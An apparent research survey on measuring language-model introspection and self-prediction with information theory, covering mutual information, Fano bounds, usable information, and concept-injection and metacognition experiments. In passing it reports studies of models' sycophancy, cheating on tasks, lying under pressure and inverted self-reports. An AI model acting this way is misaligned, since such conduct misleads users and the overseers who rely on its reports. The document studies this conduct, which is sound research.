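$$I(S;B)=\sum_{s,b}p(s,b)\log_2\frac{p(s,b)}{p(s)\,p(b)}$$

Counting works well for a yes-or-no property. With 1,000 prompts, chance alone adds less than a thousandth of a bit to the estimate. For the second character of an answer, a 26-by-26 table of letters has 676 cells, and with 1,000 prompts, unrelated predictions and answers would typically appear to share about half a bit. Researchers would have to subtract this excess or use far more prompts.

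Mutual information also doesn't measure whether a statement is true. A model that is always wrong about an evenly split yes-or-no property still gives a full bit, because we can reverse its answers. Blandfort and Pawar found that some models' statements about their own sycophancy were systematically inverted. The same problem affects Binder and colleagues' test of changed behaviour. For the ethical questions, the new behaviour was always the opposite of the old, so the predictions carried the same amount of information about both. Accuracy showed which behaviour the model was predicting, but mutual information would not have.

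### What Fano's inequality can recover

Published results often give only an accuracy. If we also know the entropy of the behaviour, we can use Fano's inequality to convert that accuracy into a minimum amount of information.

Suppose the behaviour has $M$ possible values and the prediction is wrong with probability $e$. Someone who has heard the prediction could resolve the remaining uncertainty in two steps. Finding out whether the prediction is right takes at most

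$$h(e)=e\log_2\frac1e+(1-e)\log_2\frac{1}{1-e}$$

bits. If it is right, nothing remains to be learned. If it is wrong, there are $M-1$ other possibilities, and finding out which one occurred takes at most $\log_2(M-1)$ bits. So

$$H(B\mid S)\le h(e)+e\log_2(M-1)$$

and therefore

$$I(S;B)\ge H(B)-h(e)-e\log_2(M-1)$$

The sycophancy result has two possible outcomes, so the last term is zero. The 50% baseline means the outcomes were evenly split, so $H(B)$ is 1 bit. Before allowing for sampling error, Llama's predictions about itself carried at least 0.18 bits, and GPT-4o's predictions about Llama carried at least 0.21 bits. Even if all the errors had gone in one direction, these figures would be only about 0.30 and 0.34 bits, so most of the uncertainty would remain in both cases.

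GPT-4o's average of 49.4% can't be converted to bits this way, because it covers properties with different numbers of possible values. An accuracy of 50% guarantees 0 bits for an evenly split yes-or-no property, 0.21 bits for four equally likely options, and 1.38 bits for 26 equally likely letters. The figure for letters would be lower in practice, because real answers don't use all letters equally.

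The minimum given by Fano's inequality can be far below the true value. It is 0 bits for both predictors in the table with 80 even answers, although one of them carries 0.322 bits. When the full table of predictions and outcomes is available, it is better to calculate the information from that.

### Forecasts instead of guesses

A single guess, such as "a" for the second character of an answer, doesn't show how sure the model is. This matters when the behaviour is random, as it usually is at temperature 1. Binder and colleagues describe a model that, when asked to name an animal, answers "cat" 60% of the time, "bear" 30% and "bat" 10%. The second character is therefore "a" with probability 0.7 and "e" with probability 0.3.

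A forecast with exactly these probabilities has a log loss of 0.88 bits. That is the entropy of the property, so no forecast can do better on average. A forecast of 99% for "a" and 1% for "e" gives the same best guess, so its accuracy is the same. But its overconfidence raises its log loss to 2.0 bits, twice that of a forecast of 50% for each letter.

As with predictors that read hidden states, the entropy of the property across all prompts minus the average log loss is a lower bound on the mutual information. This difference is the model's average gain over a forecaster who knows only how often each outcome occurs. Suppose that "a" is the second character in 20% of all answers and "e" in 15%. For the animal prompt, a forecaster who knows only these frequencies has a log loss of 2.45 bits, so the calibrated forecast gains 1.57 bits. Unlike mutual information, the average gain is calculated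 from the probabilities the model states, so it is negative for a model that is confidently wrong.

This measure can detect knowledge that accuracy misses. Suppose a model refuses 10% of the time on half of the prompts and 40% of the time on the other half, and forecasts both rates correctly. Its best guess for every prompt is that it won't refuse, which is right 75% of the time, no better than the baseline. The forecasts still carry 0.09 bits of information about refusal. Most behaviours that worry safety researchers are uncommon, so this case is probably typical.

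Binder and colleagues tested calibration but didn't calculate log loss. For each of 1,000 prompts, they sampled 20 answers and 20 predictions at temperature 1 and compared the frequencies. When Llama 70B predicted the second character of an animal's name, the average gap between predicted and actual frequencies was 23.0 percentage points before training and 8.7 after training to predict itself. With cross-prediction training, the gap was still 21.3 points.

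The improvement is surprising because the training examples contained only the model's answer at temperature 0, without any information about how likely the alternatives were. Yet the predictions were also well calibrated for the second and third most likely characters. Binder and colleagues suggest that the model simulates its whole distribution of answers. But the effect was less general in Llama than in GPT-4o, as self-prediction training gave Llama no clear advantage in calibration for the ethical questions and the multiple-choice options.

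We can't convert the 8.7-point gap into bits because the researchers grouped outcomes by how often they occurred and compared averages within each group, so overestimates and underestimates in the same group can cancel out. Calculating log loss wouldn't need 20 sampled predictions. If the reply is a single character, the model computes a probability for every possible reply before one is sampled, and researchers who can see those probabilities can use them as the forecast.

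### Newer models without special training

Introspect-Bench, a set of 796 problems from *Me, Myself, and π* (March 2026), tests whether models can predict themselves without any fine-tuning. It has four tasks:

- The model names the first, second or third word of the answer it would give. Scores ranged from 38% for Hermes 4 405B to 60% for Llama 3.3 70B.
- The model forecasts what it would decide about an ethical dilemma after reasoning at length.
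- Given a text it wrote, the model picks the prompt that produced it from a list of paraphrases.
- The model writes ten clues to a secret word and, in a new run, guesses the word from the clues. Every model succeeded more than 90% of the time, so this task hardly separates them.

Only the word task and the dilemma task require models to predict behaviour. Across all four tasks, models did better with their own outputs than other models did on average (p = 0.021). This was true even of Qwen3-235B, which was much worse than the others at predicting itself.

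The Introspect-Bench result extends the earlier finding to newer models, but the comparison is easier for the target model to win. Binder and colleagues trained the second model on thousands of examples of the first one's behaviour. The other models in Introspect-Bench had no such training, so they had little chance to learn how the target behaves.

The dilemma task measures self-prediction with KL divergence. The researchers generated 750 dilemmas with two options each and kept the 196 on which three other models disagreed most. They asked the model under test to reason step by step and then state a probability for each option, and averaged ten runs to get a distribution $p$. They also asked it to forecast this result without reasoning, which gave $p'$, and to answer the dilemma directly without reasoning, which gave $p^*$. They then compared $D(p\,\|\,p')$ with $D(p\,\|\,p^*)$. If the final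 choice follows $p$, expected log loss is the entropy of $p$ plus the divergence, so $D(p\,\|\,p^*) - D(p\,\|\,p')$ is the number of bits by which the forecast beats the direct answer.

GPT-5.2's forecast was much closer to its reasoned result than its direct answer was. The researchers conclude that models have access to their long-term behaviour, but a cautious forecast could produce the same pattern without such access. For example, if reasoning leads to probabilities of 70% and 30%, a direct answer of 95% and 5% diverges from them by 0.47 bits, while a forecaster who knows nothing and says 50% for each diverges by only 0.12 bits. The researchers would need to show that the forecasts also beat an uninformed one.

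Another experiment in the study suggests how models might learn to predict themselves without being taught to. The researchers trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, to respond to 500 prompts with randomly chosen words. They then asked it what its first or second word would be, which its training had not covered. It got better at naming the words it had learned to produce. Training a model to give certain answers can therefore also improve its predictions of those answers, perhaps because the prompt triggers the same word in both cases.

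Blandfort and Pawar got much weaker results when they asked about tendencies instead of single words. They tested nine kinds of behaviour, including sycophancy, cheating on tasks and lying under pressure, in models including Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. Each model estimated how often it would show a behaviour under various conditions. The correlation between estimated and measured rates was 0.04 when the model saw only a description of the situation, and 0.24 when it saw the exact test questions. If the rates had a bell-shaped distribution, a correlation of 0.24 would mean that each estimate provided about 0.04 bits of information about the measured rate.

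In one of their examples, Llama 3.3 70B predicted that it would give up a correct answer under pressure 0% of the time, whatever the subject of the question. That sounds reassuring, but a constant prediction carries 0 bits about which subjects are risky.

### Games that reward self-knowledge

Language models are trained on many human descriptions of self-doubt and confidence, so they can talk about themselves convincingly without using information about their internal states. *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs* (Ackerman, 2025) avoids this problem by not asking models about themselves. Its method is adapted from research on animals, which can't describe what they know but can decline a test they expect to fail.

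In the Delegate Game, a model either answers a hard question or passes it to a teammate whose record it has seen. The aim is to maximise the team's correct answers, so a model that can tell which questions it would get wrong should pass those to its teammate. Ackerman compared each decision with the model's performance on the same question in an earlier test, controlling for visible signs of difficulty such as the question's subject and length.

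Many models delegated more on questions they had got wrong, and newer models tended to do better, but the effect was small. Across 17 models and four sets of questions, the highest correlation was 0.3. If a model gets half of the questions right and delegates half of them, a correlation of 0.3 means that its decision fits its performance 65% of the time, which gives about 0.07 bits of information.

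A model can be confident and wrong, so whether it answered correctly is only a crude measure of its confidence. Ackerman therefore also used the entropy of the model's answer probabilities in the earlier test. This predicted delegation better, with correlations of up to nearly 0.5. The models evidently had a signal of their own uncertainty but only partly used it. Some tended not to delegate even to a teammate with a perfect record. Only Claude 3.5 Sonnet delegated well enough for the team to outscore its better member, by 5.4 and 8.6 percentage points on two of the sets.

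The Second Chance Game is closer to predicting an answer. The model sees a question from the earlier test and learns that its previous answer, which it doesn't get to see, was wrong. To change its answer on purpose, it has to work out what it would have said. Models sometimes change their answers anyway when the wording of a prompt changes, so Ackerman also ran a version in which the previous answer had merely been "lost in transmission". The score is the extra share of changed answers, divided by the largest extra share possible:

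$$\frac{\text{changes when told it was wrong}-\text{changes when told it was lost}}{1-\text{changes when told it was lost}}$$

A perfect score is 1, and the best models scored about 0.5. A model could change its answer without knowing what it was by choosing at random, picking something implausible or making its choice noisier. Ackerman tested these explanations for the models whose answer probabilities were available. Choosing at random didn't fit any model with a raised score, because all of them were right more often than chance on questions they had previously got wrong. Only GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and GPT-4o Mini had scores that none of the three explanations could account for on both sets of multiple-choice questions. They usually switched to the option that had been their second choice, and their answers didn't become noisier.

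### Results that are already in bits

No study seems to have reported how many bits of information a model's statements give about its own later behaviour. The divergences in Introspect-Bench come closest, but they measure how much a forecast improves on a direct answer, not how much it adds to knowing only the overall frequencies. Such measurements do exist for the related question of how much a model's confidence reveals about whether its answer is correct.

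Steyvers, Belem and Smyth (2025), in *Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models*, asked models to give a number between 0 and 1 for their confidence along with each answer. They then measured the share of the uncertainty about correctness that this number removes:

$$\frac{I(\text{correct};\text{confidence})}{H(\text{correct})}$$

On trivia questions, GPT-4.1 mini's stated confidence removed 5% of the uncertainty about whether its answer was right. The researchers then asked the model each training question several times and fine-tuned it to state a confidence calculated from how often its most common answer came up. After this, its stated confidence removed 27% of the uncertainty on new questions. The model got about half of these questions right both before and after fine-tuning, so there was about 1 bit of uncertainty per question,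 and its confidence removed roughly 0.05 bits before and 0.27 bits after.

The gain was smaller on school mathematics problems, where the share rose from 0% to 16%, and on medical questions, which weren't part of the training, where it rose from 10% to 13%. Training a model to state its confidence didn't reliably help it judge which of two questions it was more likely to get right. Steyvers and colleagues take this as a sign that models learn the two tasks as separate routines.

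*Do LLMs Know What They Know?* (Cacioli, 2026) used the same kind of measure but calculated confidence from the probabilities of the answer's tokens. For four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, these probabilities removed 15% to 30% of the uncertainty about whether the model answered trivia questions correctly. The most accurate model, Gemma 2, had the least informative probabilities. Estimates of information from counts are biased upward, so Cacioli shuffled the confidence values 2,000 times and subtracted the information that appeared by chance.

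Neither measure is quite self-prediction. The confidence is produced with the answer or derived from it, so the model isn't predicting its future behaviour. Correctness also depends on the facts, so a model could predict exactly what it will say but fail to predict that it is false.

The studies show that this kind of measurement is practical but easily goes wrong. In earlier versions of Cacioli's study, Mistral's model had the most informative probabilities of the four, at 33%. The marking program had often failed to recognise a correct answer inside a longer sentence, and for one model it had missed 53% of the answers that human judges accepted. After Cacioli corrected the marking, Mistral's figure fell to 21% and the model dropped to third.

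## Does a model know more about itself than an outside observer can?

Binder and colleagues concluded from their cross-prediction experiments that models have privileged access to themselves, meaning that a model can use facts about itself that an outside observer with comparable resources lacks. The possible advantage, in bits, depends on the observer's information and computing power. It is zero for an observer with the model's weights and unlimited computing power, regardless of the experimental results.

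### An observer with the weights and unlimited computing power

Let $P$ again be the prompt, $S$ the model's statement and $B$ its behaviour in a separate run, and let $W$ be the weights. The sampling routine uses separate random numbers in the two runs. Once we fix the prompt and the weights, only those random numbers can still vary, and they are independent of each other. So

$$p(s,b\mid P,W)=p(s\mid P,W)\,p(b\mid P,W)$$

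and therefore

$$I(S;B\mid P,W)=0$$

The value is exactly zero, however accurate the model's statements are. Suppose a model refuses a certain prompt 30% of the time. An observer who has worked out this rate from the weights has an expected log loss of 0.88 bits, which is the entropy of the outcome. Hearing the model predict a refusal can't reduce that loss. Seeing the hidden states behind the prediction doesn't help either, because they come from the run that produced the prediction, not the run being predicted.

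This is consistent with experiments that find positive information across many prompts. Llama 70B's predictions of its own sycophancy carried at least 0.18 bits of information about that behaviour because the prompt affects both the prediction and the behaviour. An observer who knows the prompt and can compute what the model does with it already has that information.

To express privileged access in bits, we have to take something away from the observer, either the weights or the computing power.

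### An observer who doesn't know the weights

If the observer is uncertain about $W$, the model's statement can provide evidence about it, and so about the behaviour. For a given prompt, the statement and the behaviour are related only through the weights, so the data-processing inequality gives

$$I(S;B\mid P)\le I(S;W\mid P)$$

Suppose a company has deployed one of two models, and an observer thinks each is equally likely. One model always refuses a certain prompt and the other always complies. The observer has 1 bit of uncertainty about which model was deployed. An accurate statement from the model about how it responds to the prompt would remove that uncertainty, but so would observing its response once.

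The same problem affects an experiment by Plunkett and colleagues, which Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel call the most carefully controlled positive result in this field in *Can LLMs Introspect?*. Plunkett and colleagues trained GPT-4o to make choices for 100 fictional people, each with random preferences that the training data never stated. One person might care a lot about a flat's ceiling height and little about its price. In separate conversations, the model reported how much weight it gave to each attribute, and its reports correlated with the weights that drove its choices ($r=0.54$). An untrained model's guesses did not ($r=0.10$), so common sense can't explain the result. But Singh and colleagues point out that anyone can estimate the weights by sampling enough of the model's choices, as the experimenters did.

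A record of past behaviour can replace self-knowledge. When Blandfort and Pawar gave models their own measured history, the correlation between predicted and actual rates of behaviour rose from 0.04 to 0.19. They attribute this gain to the record itself and found no sign that the models had privileged access to their own behaviour.

### An observer with limited computing power

The other repair is to limit what the observer can compute. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, start from a set $\mathcal V$ of prediction rules that the observer is able to use, such as all linear classifiers or all networks of a certain size. The uncertainty that remains for this observer is the lowest log loss that any rule in the set achieves:

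$$H_{\mathcal V}(B\mid X)=\inf_{f\in\mathcal V}\ \mathbb E\left[\log_2\frac{1}{f[X](B)}\right]$$

Here $f[X](B)$ is the probability that rule $f$ gives to the actual outcome after seeing $X$. The usable information is the reduction in log loss that $X$ makes possible:

$$I_{\mathcal V}(X\to B)=H_{\mathcal V}(B)-H_{\mathcal V}(B\mid X)$$

where $H_{\mathcal V}(B)$ is the lowest log loss without any data. The set must allow the observer to ignore $X$, so usable information is never negative on average. In a single case it can be, as *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) notes, because data can mislead a predictor. If $\mathcal V$ contains every possible rule, usable information equals mutual information.

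Unlike mutual information, usable information can increase through processing. In an example from Xu and colleagues, an observer with the public key and unlimited computing power can work out a message's plain text from its encrypted text, so both contain the same Shannon information about the sender's plans. For a reader who can't break the code, the encrypted text contains almost no usable information, and decrypting it creates some. *Data Checklist* (2024) explains that this doesn't violate the data-processing inequality, because processing only makes existing information easier to use. Usable information also depends on direction, since computing $Y$ from $X$ can be easy even when computing $X$ from $Y$ is very hard.

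Usable information is also easier to estimate than mutual information. Xu and colleagues prove that if the set of rules isn't too complex and log losses are bounded, the estimation error typically shrinks as $1/\sqrt N$ with the number of samples $N$. A trained predictor's log loss on hidden states gives only a lower bound on mutual information, but it comes close to measuring usable information directly if the predictor is nearly the best in its class.

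To find out what a model's statement adds for an observer who already has the prompt, we need the conditional version, which *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) describes as the information usable beyond another variable:

$$I_{\mathcal V}(S\to B\mid P)=H_{\mathcal V}(B\mid P)-H_{\mathcal V}(B\mid P,S)$$

A model might be able to read a cipher, and refuse the harmful requests written in it while answering the rest. If half of the requests are harmful, an observer who can't read the cipher has 1 bit of uncertainty about whether the model will refuse each one. A correct prediction by the model removes all of that uncertainty. The same prediction gives no new information to an observer who can break the cipher and run the model.

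### The self-prediction advantage

We can also compare the two forecasters directly. The self-prediction advantage is the observer's log loss minus the model's own:

$$A=L_{\text{observer}}-L_{\text{self}}$$

Both log losses contain the entropy of the behaviour, which cancels, so only the divergences remain:

$$A=\mathbb E\big[D(p\,\|\,q_{\text{observer}})-D(p\,\|\,q_{\text{self}})\big]$$

where $p$ is the true distribution of the behaviour and each $q$ is a forecast. Suppose a model refuses a prompt 30% of the time, forecasts 35% for itself, and an observer forecasts 50%. The advantage is 0.11 bits. An observer with the weights and unlimited computing power has no divergence, so the model's advantage over this observer can't be positive.

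A model can have a negative advantage over an observer and still make useful forecasts of its own behaviour. Suppose the observer's log loss is 0.5 bits and the model's is 0.6, so the model's advantage is −0.1 bits. The model may still recognise cases that the observer misses. If reading the model's forecasts lowers the observer's log loss to 0.3 bits, the forecasts have added 0.2 bits of information.

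### How much computation may the observer use?

Any such figure depends on the choice of observer, and definitions of introspection differ mainly on that choice. Comşa and Shanahan proposed a "lightweight" definition, under which a model introspects if it accurately describes an internal state that helped cause the description. Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, object that this includes too much. If an experimenter takes a sleeping person's temperature and later shows them the thermometer, the person can correctly report a fever, but so could anyone else who read the thermometer.

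They propose instead that introspection must be more reliable than any process of equal or lower computational cost that is available to a third party. If we measure reliability by log loss and the model's prediction costs $c$, the requirement is

$$L_{\text{self}}<H_{\mathcal V_c}(B\mid P)$$

where $\mathcal V_c$ contains every method the third party could use at a cost of $c$ or less. In other words, the advantage must be positive even over the best observer with the same budget. Binder and colleagues compared each model with only one other model at a time.

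The answer depends heavily on whether the third party may run the model. When the model's response is a few words long, running the prompt takes about as much computation as asking the model to predict its response, and at temperature 0 it gives the response exactly. If a third party is allowed to do this, successful predictions of short responses are not introspection. Song, Lederman and colleagues let the third party prompt the model in their discussion of temperature, yet they cite Binder's results as evidence of privileged self-access. Under the stricter reading, in which the third party may run the model, the best test would be a quick forecast of a long output, which takes far less computation than producing the output. Models have done poorly at this, although the ethical-dilemma forecasts in Introspect-Bench are a test of this kind.

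### Knowledge of language

A model might predict itself well just because it resembles itself more than it resembles any other model. Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, controlled for this using 21 open models with 1.5 to 405 billion parameters. They gave each model pairs of sentences in which only one sentence was grammatical. They measured the model's preference directly, by comparing the probabilities it assigned to the two sentences, and also asked it questions such as which was the better English sentence.

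They then correlated every model's answers with every model's probabilities. If a model's answers draw on its own knowledge, they should match its own probabilities better than they match the probabilities of a near-copy, such as a model trained in the same way from a different random starting point. The more similar two models were, the better one's answers matched the other's probabilities, but there was no further gain when the two were the same model.

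In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) accepts that similarity matters but concludes that models predict themselves best because they have privileged access to their own learned abstractions, although this doesn't show that they are aware of their own processing. The disagreement is partly about which observer to compare the model with. A near-copy has most of the same private information, so a model can fail to predict itself better than the near-copy does and still know more about itself than ordinary outsiders do.

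The questions in the grammar test were about English, so a model could answer them from what it has learned about grammar, without trying to report its own probabilities. The result shows that such answers are a poor guide to what a model would write, but not that models cannot report their own probabilities.

### Guessing one's own temperature

Comşa and Shanahan asked a model to write a sentence about elephants and then judge whether its sampling temperature was high or low. They counted a correct judgement as introspection. Song, Lederman and colleagues repeated this with two GPT and two Gemini models, but varied the request. The models nearly always reported a high temperature after writing a "crazy" sentence and a low one after a "factual" sentence, whatever the real setting was. They were also no better at judging their own temperature than at judging another model's from its text,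 and they did no better than guessing at either.

A language model can't have private information, in Shannon's sense, about its temperature. The sampling routine applies the temperature outside the network, so the temperature can affect the network's later states only through the tokens that the routine picks. The temperature $T$, the text and the model's report $S$ therefore form a Markov chain, $T\to\text{text}\to S$, and the report can't contain more information about the temperature than the text does.

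A model could still have a computational advantage. It computes its own token probabilities, so it could detect that the text contains words it assigned low probability, while another model would have to estimate those probabilities. The models in this experiment apparently didn't use this advantage.

### Labels computed from hidden states

In another group of studies, researchers ask models to report something computed from the models' own hidden states. Ji-An and colleagues, for example, sorted sentences into two classes according to the hidden states they produced in Llama 3.1 8B. They showed the model labelled examples and asked it to classify new sentences. It did well, which they took as evidence that it could monitor its own activations.

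Singh and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the same labels but gave them only each sentence's word vectors, before the network had processed any context. For labels taken from the main directions of variation in the hidden states, these classifiers matched or outperformed the model. Other labels came from a classifier that separated moral from immoral actions. When the researchers retrained that classifier on shuffled data, so that its labels no longer corresponded to anything meaningful in the text, the model's accuracy fell almost to that of always guessing the more common label.

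A similar result holds for a study in which models had to report whether a remembered fact or a contradicting statement in the prompt influenced them more. On one version of the task, Llama 3 70B chose the right category out of three in 46% of cases. A classifier that saw only the vectors for two names, such as "France" and "Rome", was right in 50% of cases.

These results show that an observer with very little computing power and no access to the hidden states could match the models. The models may still have used different cues, and other experiments of this type might require privileged access.

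### Injected concepts

Lindsey's main experiment changed the model's hidden states but not the text. To get a vector for a concept such as "bread", Lindsey took the model's activations when someone asks about bread and subtracted the average for other words. In some trials, Lindsey added this vector to the model's activations. Lindsey explained in the prompt that a researcher could inject thoughts and asked whether the model detected one.

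At the best injection layer and strength, Claude Opus 4.1 both reported an injection and named the concept about 20% of the time. In 100 trials without an injection, it never reported one. It reported the injection before it had written anything related to the concept, so it couldn't have inferred the injection from its own words. Injection didn't make the model answer "yes" more often to unrelated questions.

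The zero result for self-prediction doesn't apply here, because neither the weights nor the prompt determines whether there is an injection. An observer who sees only the prompt has 0 bits of information about the injection. Suppose half of the trials contain one, and a model says "yes" in 20% of those and never otherwise. Its answers then carry about 0.11 bits per trial about whether an injection took place. If it also names the right one of 50 equally likely concepts each time it says "yes", the total is about 0.67 bits.

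In another experiment, Lindsey forced the model to respond with an unrelated word, such as "bread", and then asked whether the model had meant to say that word. The model usually said it was an accident. It did so less often if Lindsey had injected the concept of bread before the forced word, but injecting it afterwards had no effect. This suggests that the model checks what it had been preparing to say.

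Most of the 0.67 bits come from naming the concept, and naming may not require introspection. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2026) repeated the experiment with 821 concepts in two of the largest open models. Qwen3-235B reported an injection in up to 54% of coherent responses, depending on the layer, but named the right concept in at most 14%. Three quarters of its wrong guesses were "apple". If the model could detect which concept was injected, its wrong guesses should have been related to that concept.

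Models also named the concept much less often when the injection stopped before they began their answer. The researchers conclude that models detect that something is unusual, but name the concept mostly because the injection pushes their words towards it.

They think the detection is genuine, but it is weaker than the raw rates suggest. At many layers, Qwen said that a different model had received an injection as often as it said that it had received one itself. Even at a setting where it clearly reported injections in itself more often than in a different model, it said in 29% of coherent responses that it felt as though it had hands.

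### Does detecting an anomaly count?

Singh and colleagues doubt that the models detect interventions at all. They added trials in which the activations were unchanged but the prompt told the model it was obsessed with a certain concept. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3-32B, which had reproduced Lindsey's basic pattern, often reported these as injected thoughts. Even when the researchers offered "manipulated text" as a third answer, both models failed to distinguish manipulated prompts from manipulated activations. The models' reports are consistent with a general sensitivity to anything unusual.

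Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*, reply that a model can detect an anomaly and introspect at the same time. They count a report as introspective if it depends on an internal change, doesn't rely on text the model has written, and isn't a direct translation of the change into words. They injected a concept at one of ten positions in an otherwise identical text and asked the model where the injection was, if there was one.

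Three models with 4 to 12 billion parameters found the right position 44% to 66% of the time on average, compared with 10% for guessing. Injecting random vectors of the same size left accuracy below chance, so the size of the disturbance doesn't explain the result. Accuracy would probably be lower for typical concepts, because each model was tested only on the 300 concepts it had located best in earlier trials.

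The text is the same in every trial, so a manipulated prompt can't explain this success. Singh and colleagues could accept the result and still say that the models detect an irregularity and its position. They also concede that their test is not decisive, because a system could monitor its internal states without knowing what caused them. The remaining dispute is mainly about which kinds of detection count as introspection.

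### Observers who can read the activations

An observer who sees only a model's text is a weak baseline. In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) compared a model with an observer that can read its activations. They altered the internal representation of one of nine sentences in OLMo 3 32B, an open model, and asked the model which sentence they had altered. On the same trials, a linear classifier tried to identify the sentence from the model's activations just before it answered.

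The model was right 89.6% of the time and the classifier 99.1%. If all nine sentences are equally likely, identifying the right one takes 3.17 bits of information. By Fano's inequality, the model's answers provide at least 2.4 of those bits and the classifier's at least 3.1. The classifier had learned from 288 labelled trials, while the model had no examples.

Early in training, the classifier was right 98.3% of the time, while the model was still at chance. Even in a network with random weights, the classifier reached 37.2%, compared with about 11% by chance. Rubin and colleagues conclude that the location is so easy to read from the activations that reporting it needn't involve any broad ability to inspect them. The model's accuracy also depended heavily on the set-up, falling to 37.7% when the researchers altered the sentence at a later layer.

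*Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (Ferrara, 2026) found a much wider gap. Eight open models with up to 15 billion parameters had to say whether someone had altered their computation. Given one altered and one unaltered run, an observer using only the models' reports would have picked out the altered one 50.07% of the time. Ferrara also tested a linear classifier on the activations of two of the models, and it was right in 75.0% and 95.8% of cases.

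One model, Qwen2.5-7B, always gave the same answer, so its answers carried 0 bits of information, but it stated lower confidence when its computation had been altered. A version of this model fine-tuned on 400 altered and 400 unaltered runs classified all 200 test runs correctly.

Llama 3.1 8B showed no ability in Ferrara's experiments but located 44% of injections in those of Zou and colleagues, so the result depends on the intervention and the question as well as the model. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of methods for studying what happens inside neural networks, concludes that privileged access is possible for certain tasks under favourable conditions but is neither universal nor reliable.

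### Can models control what they can't see?

A model with access to its hidden states might be able to change them on purpose. Ji-An and colleagues reported such control, but in their main set-up the model could succeed by writing text that matched the examples it had seen. Aoki, Takatsuki and colleagues tried to rule out this explanation in *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026). They borrowed a method from neuroscience in which people learn to influence their own brain activity by watching a score, without knowing what it measures.

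Aoki and colleagues had models repeat the same sentence 50 times and gave them a score after each repetition. A classifier calculated the score from the model's hidden states, for example from how positive they made the sentence appear. Someone who read only the conversation couldn't tell what the score measured. They call access to such a quantity strictly privileged, although an observer with the weights and the classifier could calculate it.

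In one condition the score rewarded positive states, in another it rewarded negative ones, and in a third it was random. The average positivity of the hidden states rose in all three, so a rise alone doesn't show that the reward had an effect. The researchers tested whether positivity ended higher when the score rewarded it than when it rewarded the opposite, and ran similar tests for moral acceptability and truth. The difference was statistically significant in 45 of 120 settings, but it was always small (below half a standard deviation for the hidden states) and inconsistent across the four models. Aoki and colleagues say that the earlier results don't establish the ability, though their own findings don't rule it out.

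### How the reports arise

*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) traces the reports to specific parts of the network. It identifies gate features that push the model towards answering "no" when it is asked about an injected vector. A very large number of other features respond to the vector and together can switch the gates off.

Zou and colleagues found a similar division among attention heads, the individual units that carry out attention. A group of 32 heads influenced whether the model reported a change, and one or two heads in a later layer influenced which position it named. When they copied the first group's outputs from a run with an injection at one position and the later heads' outputs from a run with an injection at another, the model usually named the position from the later heads' run. Restoring the first group's normal outputs suppressed the report.

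In *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026) distinguish faithful reports, which match the model's behaviour, from grounded ones, which also arise from the process behind that behaviour. They taught Qwen3-32B the random preferences of fictional characters, as in the GPT-4o experiment. Midway through training, the model's choices already matched the preferences well ($r=0.82$), but its reports did not match its choices ($r=0.25$). Later in training, the correlation between reports and choices rose to 0.83, although the researchers had never trained the model to report its preferences.

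Atkinson and colleagues then built 32 pairs of models that made similar choices, but only one model in each pair gave accurate reports. For every model, they measured which components mattered for making choices and which mattered for reporting. The overlap averaged 0.34 in models with accurate reports and 0.08 in the others, on a scale where 1 means an identical pattern. This is good evidence that the accurate reports and the choices have a common cause, though they showed it only for preferences they had trained into the models.

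### Second-order computation

Singh and colleagues argue that introspection requires second-order computation as well as privileged access. In second-order computation, part of the network represents a fact about another of its representations, such as "this answer was a guess". Using the states of earlier layers isn't enough for introspection, because every layer of a network does that. A model that judges the mood of a sentence uses earlier states, but we wouldn't say that it is introspecting on its representation of mood.

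The self-simulation that Binder and colleagues describe may give a model information that outsiders don't have, but the model only computes its answer and doesn't represent any fact about its own processing.

Measuring information in bits cannot settle whether a report involves second-order computation. Singh and colleagues imagine a rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever the length of a hidden-state vector exceeds a threshold. If a system that really monitors its own processing gave the same reports on the same trials, the joint distribution of interventions and reports would be the same for both. Mutual information depends only on that distribution, so it would also be the same, as would the log loss of any forecast based on the reports.

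Lindsey also lists a similar requirement, that the model internally represent the state as its own, and acknowledges that the experiments don't demonstrate this directly. The indirect argument is that a tendency to say "bread" doesn't by itself make the model answer "yes" when asked whether there is an injected thought, so the model must first register that something is unusual. Singh and colleagues would reply that a simple detector wired to the word "yes" could produce the same answer.

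Ferrara sets a lower bar: one part of the computation only has to read and use the state of another, and a learned association is enough. To distinguish such access from the effect of an injection that merely pushes the model towards certain words, Ferrara proposes weakening the injection until it no longer measurably changes the model's output. If the model still detects the injection, the detection can't be based on distortions in its own text.

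Information measures can at least rule out particular shortcuts. If $X$ records whether there was an intervention and $N$ is the length of the hidden-state vector, $I(S;X\mid N)$ is zero for the threshold rule, because its report depends only on the length. A positive value would show that the model's reports depend on something about the intervention besides the length, though that could still be another simple cue. Singh and colleagues would also look for evidence outside the reports, such as whether the model uses the same internal signal to hedge its answers or correct its mistakes.

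## What happens when a prediction changes the behaviour it predicts?

So far, we have assumed that predicting a model's behaviour doesn't change it. That is reasonable when the prediction and the behaviour come from separate runs, because the model never sees the prediction while it is behaving. But a model that sees a prediction of its own behaviour can react to it, and so prove it wrong or make it come true.

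### The diagonal argument

Suppose an agent reads a prediction of whether it will press a button and then does the opposite, so every prediction it reads is wrong. Even a predictor that knows the agent's code and exactly how it responds to each prediction can't show the agent a correct prediction.

Logicians call this a diagonal argument. It applies only to predictions that the agent reads. An observer who sees the prediction can predict the agent perfectly by reversing it, as long as the agent doesn't see the observer's own prediction.

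*Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) describes the same problem in Matching Pennies, a game in which two players each choose heads or tails. The first player wins if the choices match, and the second wins if they differ. If both players are deterministic programs that can predict each other perfectly, no pair of choices is possible, because the losing player would always switch. If each program runs the other's code to predict its choice, neither ever finishes.

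### Allowing probabilities

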